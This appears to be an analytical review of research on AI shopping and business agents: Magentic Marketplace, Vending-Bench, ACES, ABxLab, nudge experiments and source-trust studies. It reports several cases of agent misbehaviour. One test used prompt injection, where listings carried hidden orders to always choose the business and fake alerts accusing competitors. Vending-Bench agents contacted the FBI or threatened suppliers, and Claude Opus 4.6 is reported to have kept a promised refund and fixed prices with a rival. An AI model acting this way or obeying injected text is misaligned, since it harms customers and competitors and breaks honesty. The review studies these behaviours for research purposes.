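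The agents worked under two search conditions. With perfect search, an agent started with the three businesses that best matched its customer's request. With lexical search, it wrote its own queries, and the software matched them to menus and returned results in pages of ten.

Even with lexical search, agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the two rules that ignore amenities. The agents could learn about amenities only by asking, so the conversations were useful. With perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the maximum.

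The smaller open models varied more. GPT-OSS-20b did better than GPT-4o in the restaurant market with both perfect and lexical search. Qwen3-4b did well with perfect search but much worse with lexical search, and Qwen3-14b did badly with both. Qwen3-14b stopped before paying, criticised its own mistakes while making them, or bought repeatedly without comparing anything. These failures occurred even with three good options, so a long list can't explain them.

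### From 3 search results to 100

In a separate experiment, the team kept the lexical search and varied the number of search results from 3 to 100. Welfare fell for every model as the number of results increased. Microsoft's blog post about the study, *Magentic Marketplace*, gives approximate values from the charts. The maximum possible welfare was about 2,200.

| Model | Welfare, 3 results | Welfare, 100 results | Fall | Messages per customer, 100 results |
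|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 4.3% | 5–10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | about 8% | 5–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | about 21% | over 110 |
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 44% | about 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 65.4% | 10–15 |

The falls for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 come from the paper, and the other two were calculated from the rounded welfare figures. GPT-5's figure with 100 results is 1,400 in the blog post's text but about 1,100 in its description of the chart, which matches the paper.

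Only Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to every business on the list. Since an agent sends at least one message to each business it contacts, Claude Sonnet 4 contacted at most about 15 of 100 and GPT-5 at most about 40.

### Reasons to doubt a paradox of choice

Bansal and colleagues call this result a paradox of choice. In a talk published on Microsoft's page for *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal said that welfare dropped because the agents contacted too few businesses. The table doesn't support that explanation, since GPT-4o contacted very few businesses and lost the least welfare, while Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them and still lost about a fifth.

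The design of the market offers a simpler explanation. With three results, GPT-5 achieved welfare of about 2,000 out of a possible 2,200, so the short list must have included a good match for almost every customer. The other 97 results could raise welfare by 10% at most, and nearly all of them were poor choices. By the free-disposal argument, an agent could have ignored them and lost nothing, so the agents did make avoidable mistakes. But the experiment tested the effect of adding mostly bad options, which may differ from the effect of adding options in general.

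The agents also had little information for deciding which businesses to contact. If three of 100 restaurants are suitable and the descriptions don't distinguish them, an agent that writes to five at random has a 14% chance of reaching a suitable one. If it gets only three results, it can write to all of them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly did better than random, perhaps because they contacted businesses near the top of the results, where the closest matches are likely to be. Microsoft reports that Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted.

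GPT-5's large fall came when the team ran it with minimal reasoning, a setting that makes it answer with little intermediate work. They stress this when they report the 44%. With more reasoning, GPT-5 might have ruled out more of the unsuitable businesses.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that the effect comes partly from the design of their experiment. An agent with more results starts more conversations with unsuitable businesses. Those conversations fill its context window and make the first proposals it receives more likely to be poor. If the agent tends to accept early proposals, it makes a worse purchase.

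This could explain some of the loss, but Gemini 2.5 Flash can't simply have accepted the first proposal it received. If it had contacted 100 equally fast businesses and bought from the first to send a proposal, almost all its purchases would have been unsuitable and its welfare would have been negative, but its welfare was 1,350. Either it rejected most of the unsuitable proposals, or businesses without the wanted items rarely sent one.

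A cleaner test would add suitable and unsuitable restaurants in the same proportion as on the short list. Another test would keep three results but lengthen the conversations to show how much of the loss comes from extra text.

### Accepting the first proposal

To test whether speed gives a business an advantage, the team recorded which of three proposals each agent accepted. Every model that completed purchases favoured the first one it received. Microsoft gives these shares:

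| Model | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4b | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80.0% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Qwen3-14b accepted none of the proposals. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference for first proposals, accepting 60% of them and 13.3% of third proposals in the contractor market.

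Bansal and colleagues conclude that responding first gives a business an advantage of 10 to 30 times. All the shares in the table are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 purchases per model, so that range is imprecise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would then have accepted the first proposal 14 times and the third once. If one of those 14 purchases had gone to the third proposal instead, the ratio would have dropped from 14 to about 6.5. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the preference for first proposals, because an agent choosing at random would accept the first about five times in 15.

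The paper also describes the advantage as one of speed over quality, which is more than the test shows. Its companion test of search order used three identical businesses. If the businesses in the proposal test were also identical, the agents lost nothing by accepting the first offer. They couldn't have known that in advance, so paying without waiting was still hasty. But the test doesn't show that they would have ignored a better offer later.

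The perfect-search results suggest that some of them wouldn't have. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better there than they would have by picking at random among fully suitable businesses. An agent that accepted the first suitable proposal, whatever its price, would on average do no better than random choice. These two probably compared prices, and they could have done so by asking about menus before any business sent a formal proposal. An agent that did this and then requested a single proposal would also accept the first one it received.

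Order mattered much less when the businesses were in a list. With three identical businesses in the search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, but Qwen3-4b chose the last one 57.1% of the time in the restaurant market and 66.7% in the contractor market.

### Newer models and first offers

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Magentic experiments with 2026 models. The closest follow-up is by Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, who gave 28 models 3,600 choices between two or three New York hotels. Each model made every choice twice, with the hotels in a different order. To separate the effect of position from that of price and quality, Kireyev fitted a formula for the probability of choosing the first-listed hotel, *A*, over hotel *B*:

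$$\Pr(A) = \sigma\big(c + f(p_A) - f(p_B) + (\mathbf{x}_A - \mathbf{x}_B)\cdot\gamma\big)$$

The function *σ* converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The term *f(p)* is the effect of price, **x** lists other features such as the star rating, and *γ* contains their weights. The constant *c* is the advantage of being listed first. When two hotels are identical, everything except *c* cancels out, so a test with identical offers measures only the effect of position and can't show how easily a lower price would outweigh it.

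For example, suppose an agent accepts the first of two identical offers 93% of the time, which corresponds to a *c* of about 2.6. If the agent were as sensitive to price as GPT-5.4, the most price-sensitive model in the study, it would accept the second offer half the time when that offer was about 31% cheaper. An agent can therefore have a very strong preference between identical offers and still be highly sensitive to price.

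Five small models chose the first-listed hotel in at least 88% of cases, whatever the hotels were like. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, also strongly favored early options in the laboratory tests. Its preference evidently doesn't require a long list. GPT-5.4 passed this check and paid an average of $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini, a smaller model, paid $393 on the same tasks. Kireyev presents the check as a test for Magentic's first-proposal effect, but his models saw all the hotels at once, so his results don't show whether a 2026 model would wait for a second offer.

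Two other studies from 2026 found that early offers still influence agents, though in different ways. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, buyers and sellers posted prices in a shared market. The opening offer varied widely between runs, and the other side's first offers clustered around it, although no rule required this. The effect was strongest in agents running on a large GPT model. These agents used the first offer as a reference point, which could distort a price even if they did not accept the offer.

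*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a selling agent with three potential buyers, who opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. Before training, the agent negotiated only with the buyer who had bid $10.50 and never learned that another would pay up to $40.11. After training, it quoted its list price of $34.99 to all three before choosing one. The untrained agent was following a slightly higher bid, not the earliest one, but it still missed a comparison that would have taken a few messages. This is one example from the transcripts, so it shows that training can change the behaviour but not how often it does.

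### Manipulative descriptions

Bansal and colleagues also tested what happens when a business lies in its description. They compared an honest description with five manipulative ones and counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business.

Three descriptions used ordinary persuasion. One cited false credentials, such as a Michelin Guide listing, another cited invented reviews and 50,000 invented satisfied customers, and the third warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The other two used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the model in text it reads as data. The basic version instructed customers' agents to always choose the business. The strong version imitated an emergency alert and accused named competitors of E. coli outbreaks and credit card fraud.

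Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly made less than one payment in three to the manipulative business. Gemini 2.5 Flash was weaker against the strong prompt injection in the restaurant market, where, according to Microsoft, mean payments to the honest businesses dropped to 1.6.

GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b often sent every payment to the manipulative business after a prompt injection. False credentials and invented reviews also led GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b to send it more payments. Qwen3-14b completed too few payments to show how manipulation affected it.

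Summaries of this test differ on which models resisted the attacks. The blog post says Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of them, but the paper and the post's own chart refer to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A caption in the post describes GPT-4.1 as much more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the paper groups the two together as resistant. The caption is probably meant to say GPT-4o, since the chart's description mentions GPT-4o but not GPT-4.1. InfoQ's *AI Agents Fail Manipulation Tests in Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace Simulation* (2025) repeats the claim about Claude Sonnet 4, although its headline suggests that all the agents failed.

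InfoQ also quotes a Windows Central comment that the models became overwhelmed and indecisive, but most agents in the proposal test bought from the first business to make an offer.

None of the descriptions offered credentials that were true, so the test measures resistance to bad information rather than vigilance.

### A simulated vending machine business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could manage a simple business for months of simulated time. The researchers' company, Andon Labs, gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find suppliers, order products by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash.

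Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes and look them up later. Its score was its final net worth, including cash and unsold stock. A formula determined daily sales from prices, the weather and the day of the week. It also reduced sales by up to half when the machine offered too many products, which built choice overload into the simulated customers' behavior.

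Each model had five runs. Agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, o3-mini with $907 and GPT-4o with $335. One person who tried the task for five hours made $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results varied widely, and in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476.

### What the breakdowns looked like

Most breakdowns began with a small mistake about delivery times. A supplier's email gave the expected arrival date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed that the goods had arrived, though they often came later in the day. When the agent tried to stock the machine, it got an error and began trying to solve a problem that didn't exist. It could have checked the inventory again later or waited for the delivery notice.

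In the worst run with o3-mini, the agent first looked for someone who could fix the delivery, then began writing its actions as ordinary text instead of using the required format. For about 1,300 messages, it said it was moving to the next day but did not do so.

In the shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent also wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the simulation. It declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent checked its inventory once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. The agent then threatened legal action every day, cutting the deadline from 30 days to one second.

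Some agents recovered. One running on Gemini 2.0 Flash had stopped doing anything useful, but much later it reread an email and noticed that the goods had arrived after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It restocked and began selling again.

These failures look very different, but the initial error is a clear case of hasty action, because the agent acted on an expected delivery without checking whether it had happened. It wasn't choosing among many options, and the task was easy then. Afterwards, each failed attempt and angry email was added to the history the model read before its next step, which may have made the mistake harder to correct.

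### Whether a full context window caused them

Once an agent's history passed 30,000 tokens, it no longer saw the oldest messages. A full context window could therefore cause trouble either because the agent had a lot to read or because it could no longer see an old order. Backlund and Petersson tested for a link by comparing the average day each model's window filled with the average day its sales stopped.

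Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped on day 102, 51 days after its context window filled. Claude 3.5 Haiku's stopped on day 8, 24 days before its window filled, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before its own filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the day sales stopped and the day the window filled was only 0.167. Backlund and Petersson conclude that longer input can't be the only explanation for the breakdowns.

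That conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation is weak support for it. The low figure depends on Gemini 2.0 Pro, and the correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. The higher figure doesn't prove that a full window causes breakdowns either. An agent that uses many messages per simulated day will fill its window and reach the 2,000-message limit on an earlier day, so the two dates would tend to be correlated anyway.

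The team tested the effect of memory size more directly by running GPT-4o mini with memory windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. Agents with larger windows did worse. If the main problem had been forgetting old orders, more memory should have helped. The result suggests that extra history did some harm, although five very uneven runs per setting are not much evidence. Performance also declined over time with the smallest window. The run records show how this could happen without overload, since an agent can misread a delivery date even when it has very little else to read.

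### How newer models score

Andon Labs has since released a harder version, which Epoch AI describes in *Vending-Bench 2*. It lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports a context window of 69,000 tokens and runs of 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

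TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports final balances of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. The highest balance published since appears to be $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In that test, it competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 for the same customers, so its balance may not be comparable with those of agents running a machine alone.

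All of these agents started with $500, so the newer models can keep a business going for a simulated year, but they are still far from the best possible result. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, and $11,182 is 18% of that. The estimate isn't based on a person's attempt, and it can't be compared with the $844 from the original test.

An agent can raise its balance by breaking promises or fixing prices, without getting better at comparing suppliers or checking deliveries. According to TechRadar, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money, and in a competitive test it agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water.

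*AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, argues more generally that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. The higher scores are good evidence that complete breakdowns have become less costly or less common. Finding out whether agents still assume that a delivery has arrived would require counting the skipped checks in their records.

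## Randomised experiments on product listings

Some agents in Magentic Marketplace bought from a restaurant because it falsely claimed a Michelin listing. Experiments that randomly vary the details of product listings can measure how much such a claim affects agents' choices compared with a lower price or a better rating, which that test couldn't do.

### How shuffling isolates a cue

On a real shopping site, a product at the top of the results usually also has a good rating, many reviews and perhaps a badge from the platform. If an agent buys it, any of these cues, including its position, could be the reason.

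In a randomised experiment, the same kettle may appear at the top of the list in one trial and at the bottom in the next, with or without a badge, at a slightly higher or lower price. Over thousands of trials, the effects of the other differences average out, so the effect of the badge is the difference between how often the agent buys the kettle with it and without it.

Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock shop called ACES for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* An agent looking for toothpaste, for example, sees eight products and names one to buy. One set included a $35.97 toothpaste with a "sponsored" tag and a $12.96 toothpaste the platform had marked as its overall pick. The agent can't scroll through more pages, read individual reviews or return to a product, so the experiment measures only how it judges what is on the page.

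The researchers assume that each product *j* has a value to the agent, made up of the following parts:

$$U_j = \beta_{\text{position}} + \beta_{\text{badges}} + \beta_r\,\text{rating}_j + \beta_p \ln(\text{price}_j) + \beta_n \ln(\text{reviews}_j) + \theta_j + \varepsilon_j$$

The term *θ* covers whatever is fixed about the product, such as its brand, and *ε* is random noise. The agent picks the product with the highest value. Under the standard assumption about the noise, a cue with coefficient *β* multiplies a product's odds of being the choice by *e* to the power *β*. A product with a probability *p* of selection then moves to

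$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\beta}}$$

The overall-pick badge multiplies the odds that Claude Sonnet 4 chooses a product by 2.9 (a coefficient of 1.06). For example, it raises a 10% chance of being chosen to 24.3%.

### Badges, ratings and prices

The table shows where the same 10% product ends up after a single change. The price row follows from the published coefficients.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
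|---|---|---|---|
| Overall-pick badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Sponsored tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating up by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price down by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

All three models were more likely to choose a product the platform endorsed and slightly less likely to choose one that was advertised. An extra tenth of a star in a product's rating increased its chance of being chosen more than a 10% discount did. A tag suggesting scarcity, a familiar sales tactic, had no measurable effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to choose the product.

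Dividing one coefficient by another converts a cue into money. A badge with coefficient *β* makes up for a price increase by the factor

$$e^{\beta / |\beta_p|}$$

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the badge offset a price 2.38 times as high, so the model would be as likely to buy a toothpaste with the badge for about $24 as the same toothpaste without it for $10. The badge offset a 92% higher price for Claude Sonnet 4 and a 65% higher price for GPT-4.1.

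Advertising may still be worthwhile for the seller despite the sponsored tag's negative effect. The experiment holds position fixed, but on a real site a seller pays for the tag to get a better position, which could easily outweigh that effect.

These figures are for models from 2025, and later models may weigh the cues differently. The direction of the effects seems more stable than their size. A poster by Besbes and colleagues that features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview again reports that endorsements make agents more likely to choose a product, that sponsored tags make them less likely to, and that agents prefer products that are cheaper, better rated and more often reviewed.

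### Position on the page

Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was second or third in the top row. The increase was only half as large when the product was in the top left corner. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offset a price increase of only 17%.

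Favouring the top row is partly sensible on a real site, because the platform tries to put the most relevant products there. An agent that expects this will look biased on a shuffled page even if its habit helps users elsewhere. But such an agent should favour first place most, and the agents tested didn't do so consistently. When the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, Claude Sonnet 4 switched to favouring the first item, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. It's hard to see what either model could have learned about product quality that would justify both patterns.

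Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced their position bias. Telling them to ignore position and prioritise price made them much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the endorsement, but some position bias remained. A user's stated preference can therefore change how an agent weighs prices and endorsements, but probably can't remove its position bias.

Besbes and colleagues found that newer models had become better at simple tasks with one clearly best product. Position bias persisted, though the favoured positions changed between versions, as did the favoured products. Agents often concentrated their purchases on a few items and never bought others, and a model update could redistribute those purchases even though nothing in the shop had changed. These shifts matter a great deal to sellers, but they matter little to users if the products are about equally good, which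 can't be determined from market shares alone.

### Rewriting one description

The researchers also tested whether a seller could take advantage of these habits. They first ran 200 trials with eight products to see how often an agent bought each one. They then gave the results to a second language model, which acted for one randomly chosen seller and rewrote that seller's product description. The model was told not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. The researchers then repeated the 200 trials with the products in the same shuffled orders.

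The new description raised the product's market share by 2.7 percentage points on average with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change was not statistically significant in three quarters of the cases, but some of the other gains were large, such as 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 for a phone cover with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These sellers did not lie, unlike the restaurants with false credentials. A better description might mention something useful that the old one left out. Even so, a 20-point gain suggests that the agent's preference among the products was weak.

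### Choosing between two products

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with fewer products per choice. The experiment's software, ABxLab, sits between the agent and a shopping website and changes the text of a page before the agent reads it. The agent has two product pages open in separate tabs and must add one of the two products to its cart.

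The researchers chose 50 pairs of similar products. In some trials, they added one of ten lines below the title of one product. These included "This product is a best seller!", a claim that the review site Wirecutter had made the product its top pick, a warning that the buyer couldn't return it, and an offer to buy one and get one free. They tested every pair and line with the line on the first product, on the second, and on neither, which made 1,500 combinations per model. They then repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, and again after also making the prices equal. Altogether, 17 models completed over 80,000 trials.

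The table gives the effects in percentage points for six of the models and for a human comparison group, which took part only in the original version.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Added line | Added line, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
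| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | -0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | – | 9.9 | – |

### What a 93.2-point effect means

The largest price effect is Llama 4 Maverick's 93.2 points. This can't mean that a low price added 93.2 points to an even chance, because the total would exceed 100%. The effect is the difference between the probability of choosing a product when it is the cheaper of the two and the probability of choosing it when it is the dearer one. If the agent picks the cheaper product with probability *q*, it picks the dearer one with probability 1 − *q*, and the effect is

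$$q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$$

Setting this to 0.932 gives *q* = 0.966, which means Llama 4 Maverick chose the cheaper of the two products about 97 times in 100.

That result applies only to products with equal ratings. When ratings differed, the price effect was 30.2 points, equivalent to choosing the cheaper product about 65% of the time, other things being equal. Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents apply rules in order, comparing ratings first and turning to price when the ratings match. o3 fits this well, since its price effect rose from 15.2 points to 83.3 when ratings matched. The pattern isn't universal, though, as Claude Sonnet 4's price effect fell from 32.5 points to 20.4.

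A large effect isn't necessarily a mistake either. If two toothpastes have the same rating and the user has said nothing else, buying the cheaper one is reasonable, so an ideal shopper might score close to 100 points on that test.

GPT-5 and o3 responded strongly to the added lines when the products had the same price and rating, but weakly when they differed. For these models the lines worked mostly as tie-breakers, so they did the user little harm. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the lines substantial weight even when they could have chosen by rating or price, so a seller could more easily use such a line to win a sale from a better product.

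Order effects were also largest where little else distinguished the products. With equal ratings, 13 of the 17 models showed a significant order effect, and 12 of those favoured the product they viewed second, the reverse of the preference for first proposals in Magentic Marketplace. The exception was GPT-4.1 Nano, which favoured the first product by about 90 points in every version. Its effects for price and rating were near zero because it hardly used either one, so they aren't evidence of balanced judgement.

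### When a cue deserves trust

A cue is informative if it appears more often on good products than on bad ones. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{cue})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{bad})}$$

Suppose half of all kettles are good, and a platform gives its badge to 30% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. A kettle with the badge then has a 75% chance of being good. If every seller can add the badge at will, it may appear equally often on good and bad kettles, in which case a kettle with the badge has only a 50% chance of being good.

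The researchers assigned badges and claims to listings at random, so these cues carried no information about quality, but the agents had no way of knowing this. The results show how much weight an agent gives a cue. Whether that weight is right depends on how listings get the cue on the site where the agent will work.

A rating's usefulness depends on the number of reviews. If individual reviews vary by about one star around a product's average, the difference between two products with *n* reviews each has a standard error of

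$$\sqrt{2/n}$$

When two products have 50 reviews each, the uncertainty in the difference between their average ratings is 0.2 stars, so a gap of 0.1 could easily be chance. With 5,000 reviews each, the uncertainty is 0.02 stars, and the same gap is very probably real. An agent should therefore give more weight to a small gap when both products have many reviews. The ACES formula can't show whether agents do this, because it gives ratings and review counts separate effects and has no term for how the two combine. Even a precise average may be a poor guide to quality, since reviews can be fake or can reflect fast delivery more than the product itself. Cherep and colleagues cite earlier research in which customer ratings often correlated poorly with more objective measures of quality.

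The experiments also varied the size of the rating and price gaps. Larger gaps didn't increase the effects much, and doubling the price had a modest influence. This suggests that some agents mainly check which number is higher, and so would give a trivial difference nearly as much weight as an important one.

The ten added lines range from useful facts to plain sales talk. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price per item for anyone who needs two, so an agent isn't gullible for responding to it. The warning about returns describes the terms of sale. The Wirecutter line had the largest effect and is the hardest to judge. A real recommendation from an independent reviewer would be good evidence, but here it was only a sentence on the product page that a seller might have written. An agent in a real shop could look up the review.

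Neither ACES nor ABxLab varied the source of a claim while keeping its wording the same, so their results do not separate the effect of trust in the source from that of the message's appeal.

Agents adjust their trust in expert claims when told how the user feels about them. In a follow-up with six models, a note that the user didn't trust expert recommendations almost eliminated the effect of the added lines. When the note said the user valued them highly, agents followed the lines nearly every time, largely regardless of price and rating. This adjustment seems crude, and a user who mentions a tight budget might get the cheapest product whatever its rating.

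### What 30 people can show

Cherep and colleagues recruited 30 people through Prolific, a website for research volunteers, and each person made 50 of the same choices as the agents. The researchers conclude that agents are far more biased than people, often by a factor of three to ten.

The human estimates are too imprecise for such ratios. The price effect of 9.4 points wasn't statistically significant, so its 95% interval includes zero and, because it is centred on 9.4, must also extend to about 19 or beyond. Some models' price effects in the original version, such as o3's 15.2, are within that range. The gap on ratings is much wider, 5 points for humans against more than 60 for several models, and is unlikely to be due to chance.

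The paper also states that agents exceeded people on every dimension, but its results don't support this for the added lines. People's choices shifted by 9.9 points in the original version, and nine of the 17 models shifted by less. The claim holds for an average over the four cues, which was about 7 points for people, 13 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 31 for Claude Sonnet 4. That average counts a preference for well-rated products as a bias, just like a preference for the second tab, so an agent could lower its score by ignoring ratings.

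Another difficulty is that the 30 people have different tastes. If half prefer the cheaper product and half distrust low prices, the average effect of price is near zero even though price strongly influences everyone. A model run at a low randomness setting, as most were here, behaves more like one person answering 1,500 times. Its strong preferences would therefore show up fully in its results, while those of the human participants would partly cancel out.

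Sales data offer some support for the view that agents are unusually sensitive to ratings. Cherep and colleagues cite a field experiment at Wayfair, a furniture retailer, in which an extra half star was estimated to raise sales by about 5%. In ACES, an extra tenth of a star raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 15% and 20%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Wayfair's shoppers could leave without buying and the agents had to choose something. But that probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap.

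### How much agents uncover before choosing

In both shopping experiments, the agent could read more without penalty. An earlier study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), gave eight models a game that psychologists had already used with people. The game charged for information, which makes it possible to tell whether a model stopped sensibly or too early.

The player chooses one of several baskets. Each contains between 0 and 10 of each kind of prize, and the player knows what a prize is worth but not how many are in each basket. With prize values **p** and contents **B***ᵢ*, basket *i* pays

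$$r_i = \mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{B}_i$$

The counts are hidden in a grid, and a player usually loses two points for uncovering one. The prize values always add up to 30 and the average count is five, so a player who picks blindly earns about 150 points. In the version with default options, a player using the best possible strategy earns about 184 on average. That player uncovers the counts that matter most, such as those for a prize worth 17 points, and leaves the counts for one-point prizes covered.

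GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose without uncovering anything and earned 146.5 points, about what blind choice would give. GPT-4o Mini often uncovered whole rows or columns and earned 143, less than it would have earned by guessing, because it lost more points by uncovering them than it gained from the information. People earned 161, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each earned 163. GPT-4o Mini would rank as the most careful of these players by a count of skipped checks, although it scored lowest.

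Models that earned about as much as people could still search differently. One statistic compares how many numbers people and models uncovered, on a scale from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for completely different ones. In the version with default options, it was 0.37 for o3-Mini and above 0.7 for the GPT models. Showing the models a dozen games played by people brought GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3-Mini closer to the human pattern, with values between 0.16 and 0.34.

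These models are old now, and there are signs that newer shopping agents don't search too little. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with field data on people. The agents searched more extensively than the people. Like people, they were less likely to inspect listings further down the page, though the decline was smaller. Unlike people, they inspected listings in the middle least of all. An agent can therefore open more listings than a person and still miss a good one because of its position on the page.

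### Defaults and suggestions

The basket game also tested three common nudges, which steer a choice through the way options are presented, without removing any of them. In one version, the game offered a default basket before the player had uncovered anything. People ended up with that basket 88% of the time, compared with 51% when the game didn't offer it. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-Mini took it every time.

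Accepting the default was a good decision because it was the basket with the most prizes in total, and the models didn't have to spend points on searching. The models that always accepted it earned 179.5 points, slightly more than people's 175, although the difference wasn't significant. GPT-4o Mini gained most, rising from 143 to 179.5, because the default stopped it from buying information it didn't need. An agent that searches badly is better off accepting a well-chosen default, even though the study calls this behaviour hypersensitivity.

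Suggestions were less reliable. At the start of some rounds, the game recommended a random basket and uncovered its largest count for free. In the paper's example, the basket holds eight prizes worth 19 points each. Those prizes alone total 152 points, so the suggestion is clearly worth considering. The same suggestion would have been of little use if the prizes had been worth one point each.

People took these early suggestions 37% of the time. Every model took them more often, from 62% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 99% for Claude 3 Haiku. People earned 172 points in these rounds and no model earned more than 159. GPT-4o had earned 171 without suggestions, so its score was at least 12 points lower with them. This drop is better evidence of misplaced trust than a shift in choices alone, because it shows that the agent ended up worse off.

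When the suggestion came after the player had chosen a basket, people switched 34% of the time. Most models switched more often, sometimes to a worse basket, but Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only 13% of the time and o3-Mini 15%.

The third nudge made it cheaper to uncover the counts for one randomly chosen prize. People often started with that prize when it was valuable and less often when it wasn't, but its value made less difference to where the models started. Cherep and colleagues found that asking the models to reason step by step or showing them games played by people changed some of their choices, but neither removed their sensitivity to nudges.

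## Experiments with conflicting and planted web sources

Researchers can measure how much an agent's trust depends on who makes a claim, which the listing experiments couldn't show. To do this, they can give the agent conflicting documents and change only the source named for each version of a fact. They can also plant pages with false claims among search results and see whether the agent repeats those claims.

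### The same fact from different sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave models two tables about an invented person, place or product, so the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. The tables differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to pick the right version. The researchers wrote 7,440 pairs and tested 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families.

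Each pair appeared once without sources and once with an invented source for each table. The sources were government agencies, newspapers, named people and social media users. The effect of the sources is the change in the probability that the model chooses table *A*:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources})$$

Suppose a model chooses *A* with 50% probability when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 65% when *A* comes from a civil registry and *B* from a social media user, the registry has a 15-point advantage. Subtracting the first probability removes the effect of any existing preference for one of the answers, and showing the tables in both orders balances out the effect of position.

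All 13 models preferred a fact with a source to one marked as having none. Eleven of them ranked governments and newspapers above individual people and social media users, and governments ranked first overall. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

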